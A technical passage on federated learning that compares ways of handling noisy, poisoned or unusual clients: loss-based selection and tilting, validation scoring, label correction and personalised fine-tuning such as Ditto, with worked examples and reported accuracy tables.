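In a large network the server uses only a few clients in each round, so it can also favour high-loss clients when it chooses participants. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, do this to save time. They start from importance sampling, a technique that prefers the data with the largest gradients because these change the model most. Calculating the size of every example's gradient would need an extra pass over the data, so Oort substitutes the loss, which training produces anyway. The statistical utility of client $k$ is

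$$U_k = n_k \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in P_k} f_i^2}\,,$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Oort reduces this score for clients that would hold up the round.

The score does not distinguish between learnable and unlearnable data. A client whose labels are random sends an update close to zero, as noted earlier, but its utility stays high because the formula only adds up the sizes of the losses.

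Lai and colleagues recognise that corrupted clients may have high losses, or may report high losses on purpose, so Oort includes several safeguards. It caps each client's utility, for example at the 95th percentile. It draws participants at random from a pool of high-utility clients instead of always taking the top ones, and reserves 90% of places at first, and about 20% later, for clients it has not tried. In the experiments, it also stopped favouring a client that had been selected more than ten times. This last rule limits a corrupted client's influence, but it applies equally to an honest client whose unusual data the model still fits badly.

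Oort reached the target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times faster than random selection, but not all of this speedup supports the case for high-loss clients. In the best result, from a photograph dataset with 14,477 clients, random selection needed 4.8 times as many rounds as Oort, and the rest of the speedup came from shorter rounds. In one comparison on the same dataset, Oort's final accuracy was 64.2%, against 57.3% for random selection, though some clients took part far more often than others. Lai and colleagues also replaced labels at random, first at whole clients and then for a share of the examples at every client. Oort stayed ahead of random selection at every level of corruption they tried. This may be partly because a corrupted client, once selected, gets no extra weight in the average.

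### TERM and the sign of the tilt

Tilted empirical risk minimisation, or TERM, can favour either high or low losses, depending on the sign of one number. Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025), in *FedTilt*, give its general formula. With clients as the units, it is

$$\tilde F(t; w) = \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_k p_k\, e^{t F_k(w)},$$

where $t$ is called the tilt. The client weights follow from the gradient. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its argument divided by the argument, and the gradient of $e^{tF_k}$ is $t\,e^{tF_k}\nabla F_k$. The factor $t$ cancels the $1/t$ in front, which leaves

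$$\nabla \tilde F = \sum_k \alpha_k \nabla F_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{tF_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{tF_j}}.$$

With clients of equal size, TERM's weights are proportional to $e^{tF_k}$, where $t$ is the tilt and $F_k$ is the client's loss. In the same five-client example, four clients have a loss of 0.5 and one has a loss of 2.0. At $t=0$, TERM is the ordinary average and the outlier has 20% of the weight. Its share rises to $e^{2}/(4e^{0.5}+e^{2})$, or 53%, at $t=1$ and falls to 5% at $t=-1$. A very large positive tilt approaches AFL's worst-client objective, and a very large negative one puts nearly all the weight on the clients with the lowest loss.

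TERM's weights depend on the differences between losses, while q-FFL's depend on their ratios, so a given tilt in TERM has less effect as the losses shrink. If all five losses fell to a tenth of their values, the outlier's share would drop to 22.5% under TERM with $t=1$ but stay at 50% under q-FFL with $q=1$.

Choosing the sign of $t$ means assuming a cause for the high loss. A positive tilt makes sense if the client's data are correct and the model has not yet learned them. If the data are wrong, a negative tilt makes more sense, and it has much the same effect as the down-weighting in ARFL. The loss alone is not enough to tell which case applies. For example, if the client with a loss of 1.86 from the earlier calculation is grouped with nine clients that each have a loss of 0.105, it gets 39% of the weight at $t=1$ and 2% at $t=-1$, whether its labels are wrong or its images are unfamiliar.

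If the tilt is positive, clients with unfamiliar images and clients with random labels end up with different weights later in training. As the model learns the unfamiliar images, their loss falls and those clients lose their extra weight. Loss on random labels stays high unless the model memorises them, so clients with random labels keep their extra weight.

### Accuracy with poisoned labels

In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) measured how much this lowers accuracy. They trained models on Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, gave some clients uniformly random labels, and tested only on the honest clients. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent.

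| Dataset | Poisoned clients | Plain averaging | TERM, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 89.7 | 75.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 85.5 | 63.7 |
| FEMNIST | none | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| FEMNIST | 20% | 77.3 | 63.6 |
| FEMNIST | 50% | 72.7 | 56.2 |

With a fifth of the clients poisoned on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points under plain averaging and by 15.8 under TERM. TERM is meant to make accuracy more even across clients, but the standard deviation between honest clients rose from 7 to 12 points, while under plain averaging it stayed at 8. Larger tilts, of 2 and 5, did more damage.

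A simplified calculation with five equal clients helps explain the difference. One client draws its labels at random from ten classes, and the model gives the true class a probability $p$ and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. The average loss is lowest at $p=0.82$. The random labels do little harm in that case because they are spread over all the classes, so no wrong class gains much probability. TERM with $t=1$ gives $p\approx0.46$ and puts 61% of the weight on the client with random labels. The true class is still the most probable in this idealised case, but a network trained on limited data has a smaller margin for error.

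This is a serious objection to a positive tilt, and it applies even without malice, because the poisoned devices trained normally on bad labels, as a device with a labelling fault would. TERM also gained little on clean data. It reduced the standard deviation between clients by one point on Fashion-MNIST and did not change it on FEMNIST. A negative tilt might have worked better against the poisoned clients, but it would also have given less weight to honest outliers, and Li and colleagues did not test one in these comparisons. They instead propose training a separate model for each client.

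### Discounting examples instead of clients

A client can hold both rare, correct examples and corrupted ones. A single weight for the whole client then treats one of the two groups wrongly. Two methods from 2025 assign weights to individual examples as well as to clients.

FedTilt applies TERM twice within each client, first to the examples in each class with a tilt $\lambda$, and then to the losses of the classes with a tilt $\tau$. With a negative $\lambda$ and a positive $\tau$, the client should learn more from classes its model predicts badly while ignoring odd examples within them. For example, if one example in ten within a class has a loss of 4.50 and the others have 0.105, setting $\lambda=-1$ reduces the odd example's weight in that class from 10% to 0.14%.

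A third tilt, $q$, acts between clients, but it applies to the distance between each client's model and the global model rather than to the losses. A large positive $q$ moves the global model to the point that minimizes the distance to the farthest client model. If nine of ten clients return the same model and the tenth, an attacker, returns a distant one, the global model ends up halfway between the two, whereas plain averaging would place it a tenth of the way from the shared model to the attacker's.

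Zhang and colleagues tested FedTilt with corrupted pixels and random noise in images, but not with attackers. When they corrupted 30% of the pixels in 30% of the training images in every round, FedTilt reached 98.5% on MNIST, compared with 95.6% for FedAvg. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, FedTilt scored less than half a percentage point higher than FedAvg.

FedTilt needs no trusted data to set its weights, but the operator has to choose the tilts, and the best values are hard to predict from the kind of fault. Zhang and colleagues used a negative $\tau$ and a positive $\lambda$ for corrupted pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a positive $\tau$ and a negative $\lambda$ worked best for added noise on the same datasets. An operator who doesn't know which fault is present would have to try several settings and compare their accuracy on data known to be good.

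*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) keeps AFL's worst mixture of clients and adds a score $h$ that is high for examples that look like errors. Each client searches near one of its examples for a similar one on which the model does worse, with a penalty for moving away from the original. The client then subtracts $h$ from the loss and gives the example a weight that grows exponentially with the result.

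If we leave out the search and set the scale of the exponent to one, an example with a loss of 4.50 and a suspicion score of 0 gets a weight of $e^{4.5}$, about 90. With a score of 5, its weight is $e^{-0.5}$, about 0.61, which is less than the 1.11 of an ordinary example with a loss of 0.105. A high-loss example therefore gets extra weight only if the score does not mark it as an error.

In a test on artificial data, three clients held 100, 200 and 500 examples. Wang and colleagues multiplied the values in 5% or 10% of each client's data to create extreme errors. AFL reached 61.5% accuracy on clean test data, and the new method reached 95.4%. The score in this test was well suited to extreme errors because it grew with the distance from an estimate of the clean data's mean.

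The method thus needs prior knowledge of what an error looks like. In medicine, this could be a range of physiologically possible measurements. A score based on distance from the mean would also discount a patient whose measurements are correct but unusual because of a rare condition. Wang and colleagues stress that data that look abnormal at one client may be normal or valuable at another, but the server sends the same scoring rule to every client. Wang and colleagues leave hostile clients to other methods. A client that sends a false update can ignore the score.

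### Testing updates for what they add

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, give more weight to clients whose updates help where the model is weak. The server tests every returned model on its own trusted data, one class at a time. Client $k$ gets the score

$$S_k = \sum_c \left[\max\!\left(1, \left(\frac{\bar L_c}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right) \frac{s_1(\bar L_c - L_{c,k})}{\mathrm{MAD}_c} + C s_1\right],$$

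and the server weights the updates by these scores. Here $L_{c,k}$ is the loss of the client's model on class $c$, $\bar L_c$ is the average of that loss over the clients, and $\bar L$ is the average over all the trusted data. $\mathrm{MAD}_c$ measures how widely the losses on class $c$ are spread. The fraction is positive if the client's model beats the average on that class. The factor in front makes this count for more on classes that the models generally predict badly, and the last term gives an average client a basic score.

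The factor for weak classes helps the hospital in the earlier example, which ranked low on average trusted loss although its model's loss was 2.0 lower on a rare condition and only 0.03 higher on everything else. Suppose ten clients take part, the other nine return equally good models, and the average losses are 3.0 on the rare class and 0.2 on the common one. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $C$ are all 3, the starting values used by Valadi and colleagues, and the spread is the mean absolute deviation between clients, the hospital gets 57% of the weight. Without the factor, its advantage on the rare class and its disadvantage on the common one would cancel exactly, and it would get 10%.

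A client with random labels gets no such reward, because its model does not improve on correctly labelled examples. In one test, training with FedVal still converged when 80% of clients were malicious, while Multi-Krum and a rule that drops the clients with the highest trusted losses failed at 40%. FedVal also helped rare groups. On FEMNIST, it raised accuracy on lowercase letters to 53%, from 32% with FedAvg. In a dataset of US incomes, recall for underrepresented groups (the share of actual positives that the model finds) rose from 19% to 50% after Valadi and colleagues added recall for those groups to the score.

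FedVal needs labelled trusted data with enough examples of every class or group that the operator wants to protect. About ten examples per class were enough to resist the attacks on CIFAR-10, but even ten may be hard to find for a rare disease, and with so few, chance results can change a client's weight a lot. The server also has to see each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents. Valadi and colleagues have not tested the method on regression, where losses have no natural limit and colluding attackers might distort the averages that the scores depend on. If a condition is missing from the trusted data, learning to recognise it does not raise a model's score.

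## The case for correcting the data and readmitting the client

Exclusion and reweighting leave a client's data unchanged. A third response is to correct the data and then let the client take part as before. If a client has 1,000 photographs and 400 are mislabelled, the model could learn from all 1,000 once the labels were corrected. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) object in *FedCorr* that many defences treat clients with unusual updates as malicious, although some of these clients only have poor labels. On this view, a client should be excluded only until its data are corrected, whereas ClipFL drops clients permanently.

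*Federated Noisy Client Learning* (Tam, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which noisy clients learned something useful even before their labels were corrected. Ten clients trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, and five of them had random errors in half their labels. In the early layers, the features computed by the noisy clients' models closely resembled those of the clean clients' models. The differences grew towards the final layers, which turn features into class predictions.

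The server cannot see the clients' data, so each client has to relabel its own, using the global model's predictions as a guide. But wrong labels also damage the global model, so correction methods first look for a group of cleaner clients.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

FedCorr, the method of Xu and colleagues, finds these clients with a measure of how widely a model's predictions spread. In a space of $m$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as $r^m$ when its radius $r$ grows. If doubling the radius around a point brings in four times as many neighbours, the data around that point are two-dimensional, and if it brings in eight times as many, they are three-dimensional. Let $F_x(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, at $x$ is

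$$\mathrm{LID}_x = \lim_{r \to 0}\, \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\log F_x((1+\varepsilon)r) - \log F_x(r)}{\log(1+\varepsilon)},$$

which equals $m$ when $F_x(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$. With a finite sample, FedCorr estimates it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the largest of which is $r_{\max}$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}.$$

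For example, four neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give an estimate of 1.7, while neighbours at 0.30, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.40 give 8.5. The second estimate is higher because the distances are bunched near the largest one, as expected in many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

The points in FedCorr are the local model's prediction vectors, which each list the class probabilities for one example. After training on clean data, these vectors cluster tightly around the corners of the space, where one class has a probability of one. Random label errors pull predictions towards different corners, so the clusters spread out and the LID rises. Each client computes the estimate with $k=20$, averages it over its examples, and sends the average to the server.

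The scores of clean and noisy clients start to overlap later in training, as the models memorise some wrong labels and the clients correct others. The server therefore adds up each client's scores from all passes so far, which keeps the two groups further apart.

### One client's path through FedCorr

FedCorr has three stages. These are its settings for CIFAR-10 with 100 clients:

1. *Pre-processing.* The server makes five passes through the clients, training on one client at a time. After each pass, it fits two bell curves to the summed LID scores and assigns each client to a clean or a noisy group. Each noisy client then fits two bell curves to its examples' losses, and the share of examples in the high-loss group is its estimated noise level. Among the half of that group with the highest losses, the client replaces a label if the global model gives some class a probability of at least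 0.5.
2. *Global fine-tuning.* The server trains for 500 rounds using only clients with an estimated noise level of at most 10%. The other clients then relabel every example for which the fine-tuned model gives some class at least 0.5.
3. *Ordinary training.* All the clients take part in another 450 rounds of FedAvg.

In the first stage, a penalty also keeps a noisy client's model close to the global one, and the penalty grows with the estimated noise level.

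In an illustrative case, a client has 500 images, 200 of them mislabelled. After the first pass, its LID score puts it in the noisy group. The client finds 210 examples with high losses, so its estimated noise level is 42%. Of these examples, 190 are mislabelled and 20 are correctly labelled but hard. The global model is confident about 80 of the 105 examples with the highest losses. The client relabels those 80, which corrects 72 wrong labels but replaces four correct labels with wrong ones, leaving 132 images mislabelled.

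After five passes, 75 of the client's 500 images (15%) are still in its high-loss group, so the client does not take part in the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then labels 480 of the images with high confidence, 460 of them correctly. The other 20 images keep their existing labels, five of which are wrong. The client returns to training with 25 wrong labels instead of 200, and the global model gains 475 correctly labelled images that it would have lost if the client had been permanently excluded.

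### Other ways to correct labels

Fed-NCL, the method of Tam and colleagues, finds noisy clients by multiplying each client's average loss by the squared distance between its model and the global model. The product is called the reliability score, although a high score means that the client is *less* reliable. The server flags clients whose score exceeds the mean by more than 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would flag about 27% of clients in a round even if nothing was wrong. Only clients flagged in more than 36 of the first 60 rounds have to relabel their data, so an occasional high score does no lasting harm. A client whose data always differ from the others' could still exceed that limit. It is also unclear whether Fed-NCL computes the loss with the global model, as in the description, or with the client's own model, as in the formula.

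*Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaskedOptim, which turns each label at a noisy client into a set of probabilities that training can adjust. One term in the training loss brings these probabilities and the model's predictions closer together, and another pulls the probabilities back towards the recorded label. A third pushes the model towards a definite prediction, but a mask limits this term to the 80% of examples with the smallest losses, whose labels are more likely to be right. At the end of a round, the client averages the adjusted label with the model's prediction. For example, if the label gives the recorded class 0.7 and another class 0.3, and the model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the other class becomes more probable. MaskedOptim has no confidence threshold, so the pull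 towards the recorded label is the main safeguard against overcorrection.

*FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) finds noisy clients from their image features instead of their losses, and corrects them without using predictions. For each class, a client collects the features of all images with that label and computes their main direction, the leading singular vector of the feature matrix. If the labels are right, these directions differ clearly between classes. Random label errors mix the classes and make the directions more alike. Each client sends the server the mean and mean square of the similarities between its class directions, and the server uses these two numbers to divide the clients into a clean group and a noisy group.

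The clean clients' directions then serve as references for the others. A noisy client relabels an image as a given class only if the image's features align best with that class's main direction and also have the smallest component along its residual directions, which capture the remaining variation. The clients repeat this every 20 rounds. Meanwhile, the noisy clients keep training, partly on their labels and partly on the global model's predictions, and the server gives less weight to those whose models are far from every clean client's.

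### Gains over plain averaging

The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with FedAvg before the arrow and the correction method after it. The measure is recall averaged over the classes for MaskedOptim and test accuracy for the others. Only the two figures within a cell are directly comparable.

| Method | Label noise | Even or mildly uneven data | More uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedCorr | about 60% of 100 clients, 50–100% of their labels redrawn at random | 81.2 → 92.5 | 67.8 → 81.6 |
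| Fed-NCL | about 30% of 20 clients, all their labels | 51.2 → 78.0 | 53.5 → 77.2 |
| Fed-NCL | 20 clients with varying shares of wrong labels | 51.2 → 62.9 | 52.8 → 57.2 |
| MaskedOptim | 100 clients, share of wrong labels rising from 0 to 80% | not tested | 45.3 → 61.7 |
| MaskedOptim | human annotation errors, 40% of labels | 87.3 → 87.8 | 73.4 → 81.4 |
| FedSIR | 5 or 7 of 10 clients, 30% of their labels | 84.6 → 85.7 | 73.7 → 78.7 |
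| FedSIR | 5 or 7 of 10 clients, 90% of their labels | 40.9 → 84.4 | 68.9 → 77.9 |

All of these gains remain to some extent when the data are unevenly spread. Fed-NCL's gain with varying noise shrinks from 11.7 to 4.3 percentage points, while MaskedOptim's gain with human errors grows from 0.5 to 8. MaskedOptim's gain was small with evenly spread data because human errors did little damage there.

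FedCorr's gains did not hold up in a later comparison by Gholami and colleagues, who used ten clients and a pretrained network. On their most uneven split, FedCorr reached 62.5% accuracy when 30% of the noisy clients' labels were wrong and 52.0% when 90% were wrong, while FedAvg reached 73.7% and 68.9%. On the two milder splits, FedCorr beat FedAvg only when at least 80% of those labels were wrong. One possible reason for the weak results is that FedCorr's first stage trains on one client at a time. If each client holds only a few classes, the model may forget the others as it moves between clients. Gholami and colleagues were also proposing a competing method, which gave them less reason to tune FedCorr carefully, so their results do not settle the matter.

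Gains are smaller on Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with labels taken from shopping websites, about 39% of them wrong. Xu and colleagues report 72.6% accuracy for FedCorr and 70.5% for FedAvg. Jiang and colleagues measured 71.9% for MaskedOptim, 69.9% for FedCorr and 69.3% for FedAvg. On AGNews, a collection of news articles, MaskedOptim scored slightly below FedAvg under three of four noise patterns and 1.6 points above it under the fourth.

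### What relabelling and readmission contribute

Each of these methods combines relabelling with other changes to training, and the other changes account for much of the improvement. When Xu and colleagues removed relabelling from FedCorr, accuracy on CIFAR-10 data spread evenly across clients fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Removing the one-client-at-a-time schedule lowered it by 8 to 18 points. In the hardest setting, where about 80% of clients were noisy, FedCorr without that schedule reached 72.7%, barely above FedAvg's 72.0%.

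The last stage, which readmits the noisy clients, added between 0.5 and 1.6 points. It added 0.7 points even when no client had wrong labels and there were none to readmit, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

Relabelling improved Fed-NCL's results on uneven data by 12 points when about 30% of clients had entirely wrong labels, but by only 1.5 points when about 20% did. When all clients had varying amounts of noise, it added at most 0.14 points. Jiang and colleagues also tested FedNoRo, which trains noisy clients partly on the global model's predictions without explicitly changing their labels. With up to 80% of labels wrong, FedNoRo reached a recall of 57.4%. This was 12 points above FedAvg, so most of MaskedOptim's 16-point gain over FedAvg was possible without explicit relabelling.

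Gholami and colleagues compare correction directly with exclusion. They trained with ten clients, seven of them noisy, on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data:

| Treatment of the seven noisy clients | 30% of labels wrong | 70% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Keep them, without relabelling | 85.1 | 82.9 | 80.0 |
| Keep them and relabel | 85.2 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

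With ten clean clients, FedAvg reached 87.2%. The comparison slightly favours correction, because the runs that kept the noisy clients also compensated for uneven class frequencies and the exclusion run apparently did not. When 30% of the labels were wrong, almost all of the advantage over exclusion came from keeping the clients, and relabelling added only 0.1 points. When 90% were wrong, keeping the clients without relabelling was worse than excluding them, and relabelling raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Repairing labels is therefore most valuable when most of them are wrong but the images are sound.

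### Rare but correct labels

Relabelling with the global model's predictions assumes that a recorded label is wrong whenever the model confidently predicts a different one. In the earlier example, nine clients label an input A and the tenth correctly labels it B. The global model gives A a probability of 0.9, above FedCorr's threshold of 0.5. If FedCorr puts the tenth client in the noisy group, the client replaces B with A and its loss on that input falls from 2.30 to 0.105. The model is wrong for that client's users, but the lower loss looks like a successful repair and the client's training data no longer show the error. Unless the client keeps its original labels, it also cannot fine-tune its own model on them later.

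Something similar can happen with rare classes, even when everyone agrees on the correct label. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FedRG*, point out that a model trained on few examples of a class has high losses on it whether or not the labels are right. A filter based on high loss therefore flags many correct labels as errors. It also misses some wrong labels, because a network that trains long enough memorises them and their losses fall.

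Their alternative learns to group similar images without using labels, then checks whether each label fits its image's group. Suppose 90% of the images labelled "cat" belong to one group and 10% to another. An image that belongs to the first group with probability 0.95 gets a score of $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$ for the label "cat". One that belongs to the second group with the same probability gets 0.14, which suggests a wrong label. The score does not depend on how well a classifier has learned the class, so it should treat rare examples more fairly than a loss does. But the percentages are unreliable when a class has only a handful of images.

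None of the four relabelling methods was tested on a client whose correct labels differ from everyone else's, because the experiments used image and news datasets with one intended label per example. Xu and colleagues did check whether FedCorr overcorrects clean clients. It estimated a noise level of exactly zero for most of them and so left their labels alone. But its accuracy on evenly spread CIFAR-10 data was slightly lower with no noise (93.8%) than when about 40% of clients had noisy labels (94.2%). Xu and colleagues suspect that relabelling had introduced errors, though the gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

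Jiang and colleagues suggest using the corrected labels more cautiously, by having people at the client review only the examples where the old and new labels disagree. This takes much less work than checking everything, and a doctor who recognises a rare condition can reject the model's label.

### Systematic errors

Random errors make a client's data look disordered, but a systematic error may not. Suppose a client swaps the codes for cats and dogs throughout its data. Once its local model has learned the swap, its prediction vectors are the same as before with two coordinates exchanged, so the distances between them and the LID do not change. FedSIR's similarity scores do not change either, because every image labelled "cat" now shows a dog and the two classes remain just as distinct. Both methods could therefore place the client in the clean group. In FedSIR, the client's swapped labels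 would then help to set the reference directions for correcting other clients. Fed-NCL is more likely to detect the swap, because the client's model would move away from the global one.

The same insensitivity can protect an honest client with unusual but consistent labels, but it also prevents LID and class similarity from distinguishing that client from one with swapped codes.

Faulty inputs need a different repair from wrong labels. In the banking app that Augenstein and colleagues simulated, the software inverted the images but the labels were correct. A client that relabelled those images with the global model's confident but wrong predictions would replace correct labels with wrong ones. The software needs fixing, which no relabelling method can do. Tam and colleagues say their approach could treat noisy inputs in a similar way, but they tested it only on label noise.

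The experiments only partly tested systematic label errors. Jiang and colleagues changed up to 40% of a client's labels in each class to one particular other class, and MaskedOptim raised recall from 64.7% to 73.5%. Most labels in each class were still correct, so this is easier than a complete swap. Human errors and web labels also include regular confusions between similar classes, but none of these tests included a client with its own consistent labeling scheme. Gholami and colleagues tested only random errors and left other patterns to future work.

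### Clients that do not cooperate

All four methods rely on the noisy client to relabel its own data, and the server cannot check that it has done so. In FedCorr, an attacker could report a low LID score, join the clean group and take part in the fine-tuning, which produces the model used to correct the other clients' labels. If 60 of 100 equal clients are noisy and left out of it, the attacker's average share of the weight rises from 1% to 2.5%. In FedSIR, a client that reports false similarity scores could supply false reference directions.

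Some parts of these methods do not depend on clients reporting honestly. In Fed-NCL, the server itself computes the distance between models, and MaskedOptim combines updates with a geometric median. But none of the four sets of experiments included an attacker that lied about its scores or skipped the relabelling, and Jiang and colleagues leave malicious clients to future work.

Xu and colleagues also describe a milder abuse, which they did not test. A client could assign random labels to unlabelled data, join FedCorr and receive usable labels, benefiting from careful annotation that other clients paid for. Clients that join late are also a problem, even if they are honest. FedCorr adds up LID scores over all passes, so a late client has a lower total and may be classified as clean even if its labels are noisy.

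## The case for fine-tuning a separate model for each client

Exclusion, reweighting and relabelling all produce one global model that every client has to use. Fine-tuning drops that requirement. The server protects the global model from harmful updates, if necessary by excluding clients or using a robust aggregation rule. Every client, including any that were excluded, then fine-tunes its own copy.

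Li and colleagues, whose experiments showed that TERM performs badly with poisoned labels, say that heterogeneity causes the conflict between helping unusual clients and resisting corrupted ones. In *Ditto*, they propose personal models to avoid this conflict. An honest outlier can then get good predictions even if the global model fits its data poorly.

### Plain fine-tuning and Ditto

In plain fine-tuning, only the number and size of a client's local steps limit how far its copy moves from the finished global model $w^*$. *Federated Asymptotics* (Cheng, Chadha and Duchi, 2022) analyses fine-tuning for linear regression when each client has fewer examples than the model has parameters. Many different models then fit the client's data exactly, and fine-tuning until the loss stops falling reaches the one closest to $w^*$. The global model therefore still determines whatever the local data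 do not, which is the advantage over training from scratch.

Ditto limits the distance explicitly. Client $k$ looks for a personal model $v_k$ that minimises

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the second term vanishes and the client trains a purely local model. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, the penalty for departing from $w^*$ dominates and the personal model converges to the global one.

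In the earlier example, nine clients label an input A, the tenth correctly labels it B, and the global model gives B a probability of 0.1. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of A against B. With $\lambda = 1$, the tenth client's personal model gives B a probability of 0.20, and its loss falls from 2.30 to 1.62. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability is 0.70 and the loss is 0.36. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The other nine clients' models don't change.

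Ditto trains the global and personal models in alternation, by adding a step to each round of FedAvg. After a client has trained its copy of the current global model $w^t$, it also takes a few steps on its personal model,

$$v_k \leftarrow v_k - \eta\,(\nabla F_k(v_k) + \lambda (v_k - w^t)),$$

and stores the result. It sends the server only the ordinary FedAvg update.

The personal model never leaves the client, so Ditto needs no more communication than FedAvg. But the client does more computation and has to store $v_k$ between its turns. These demands suit hospitals better than phones that take part once or never. Those phones can still get a personal model by minimising the same objective after global training.

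Alternating between global and personal updates gives the same answer as fine-tuning at the end when the loss is strongly convex, and so has a single minimum, but it may not for neural networks. When 20% of clients sent altered models designed to dominate the average, Li and colleagues got better results from alternating, even when they picked the best number of fine-tuning steps. They suggest that the global model improves at first and is corrupted later, so a personal model that follows it from the start can benefit from the good early rounds. Stopping global training early and then fine-tuning could also work well, but they could not tell when to stop from the training loss and validation accuracy across all clients.

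Ditto alone does not protect the global model, because corrupted clients still send updates to the server. To limit their influence, the server can replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule.

### How close to stay to the global model

Li and colleagues work out the best $\lambda$ for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number, such as the average of some measurement among its patients. The true values differ between clients, with variance $\tau^2$ around a common centre. Each client has $n$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and their mean, $\bar x_k$, is its local estimate. The global estimate $w^*$ is the average of all the local ones. With $F_k(v) = \frac{1}{2}(v - \bar x_k)^2$, setting the derivative of Ditto's objective to zero gives

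$$v_k = \frac{\bar x_k + \lambda w^*}{1+\lambda}.$$

The personal estimate is thus a weighted mean of the local and global ones. Now suppose that $K_a$ of the $K$ clients are attackers, whose values scatter around the same centre with a larger variance $\tau_a^2$. The $\lambda$ with the lowest expected error for an honest client is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{K}{K\tau^2 + \frac{K_a}{K-1}(\tau_a^2 - \tau^2)}.$$

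Without attackers this reduces to $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$, the noise variance of the local estimate divided by the variance between clients. If ten clients have ten measurements each, with a noise variance of 1 and a between-client variance of 0.1, then $\lambda^* = 0.1/0.1 = 1.0$, and each client should give the local and global estimates equal weight. Each estimate alone has an expected squared error of 0.1, because the local one is noisy and the global one estimates the average across clients instead of the client's own value. Combining them reduces the error to 0.055.

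If three of the ten clients are attackers with a variance of 3.1, the denominator of the second fraction doubles from 1 to 2 and $\lambda^*$ falls to 0.5. The global estimate then gets a third of the weight. Its error has risen to 0.19, but the personal estimate's error is only 0.070. A client that did not know about the attackers and kept $\lambda = 1$ would have an error of 0.078, so in this case the wrong guess adds only 0.008 to the error.

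More data favour the local model because they reduce its noise. With 100 measurements instead of ten and no attackers, $\lambda^*$ drops to 0.1. It also drops to 0.1 if the client keeps its ten measurements but the between-client variance is 1, because the other clients' values then reveal less about its own. Attackers also strengthen the case for the local model, because they make the global estimate less reliable but leave the local one unchanged. With attackers, the best $\lambda$ is finite even if all honest clients have identical true values.

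Of all values of $\lambda$, $\lambda^*$ also makes errors most even across honest clients. But to compute $\lambda^*$, the client must know $\tau$ and the number and strength of the attackers. The formula also assumes that the attackers' values scatter around the honest centre, so that their errors partly cancel. Attackers who all push in one direction would do more damage.

One $\lambda$ for everyone is also a compromise, since an outlier should stay further from the global model than a typical client. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, give a formula that takes this into account. Let $a$ be the share of weight that a client gives to the server's robust aggregate, with the rest going to its local estimate. Minimising an upper bound on the client's error gives

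$$a^* = \frac{s}{(1+\kappa)s + d_k^2 + \kappa\Delta^2}, \qquad s = \Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $H$ is the number of honest clients, $d_k$ is the distance from client $k$'s true value to the honest average, and $\Delta^2$ is the mean of $d_k^2$ over honest clients. The number $\kappa$ measures how far attackers can distort the aggregate.

With ten honest clients, the same noise as before and $\kappa = 0$, a typical client has $d_k^2 = 0.09$ and $a^* = 0.5$, which matches Ditto at $\lambda = 1$. A client about three times as far from the average has $d_k^2 = 0.9$ and $a^* = 0.09$, so it should rely almost entirely on its own data. If $\kappa$ rises to 0.5, the typical client's $a^*$ falls to 1/3.

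Allouah and colleagues conclude that clients with simple tasks often do better training alone when attackers are present. This does not hold for noisier tasks. In a simulation with 600 clients, 150 of them attackers, and 20 very noisy observations per client, the right amount of collaboration halved the error compared with using only the client's own data.

### Accuracy with half the clients poisoned

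In their 2021 experiments, Li and colleagues used FEMNIST and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with one client per celebrity and a yes-or-no label. They corrupted the labels of half the clients in each dataset, using random labels on FEMNIST and flipped labels on CelebA. The table shows mean test accuracy in per cent, measured on the benign clients only.

| Model | FEMNIST, clean | FEMNIST, half poisoned | CelebA, clean | CelebA, half poisoned |
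|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 80.4 | 72.7 | 91.1 | 53.8 |
| Purely local | 62.8 | 62.7 | 69.2 | 68.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.5 | 73.4 | 91.2 | 72.1 |
| Ditto | 83.6 | 76.7 | 91.4 | 72.1 |

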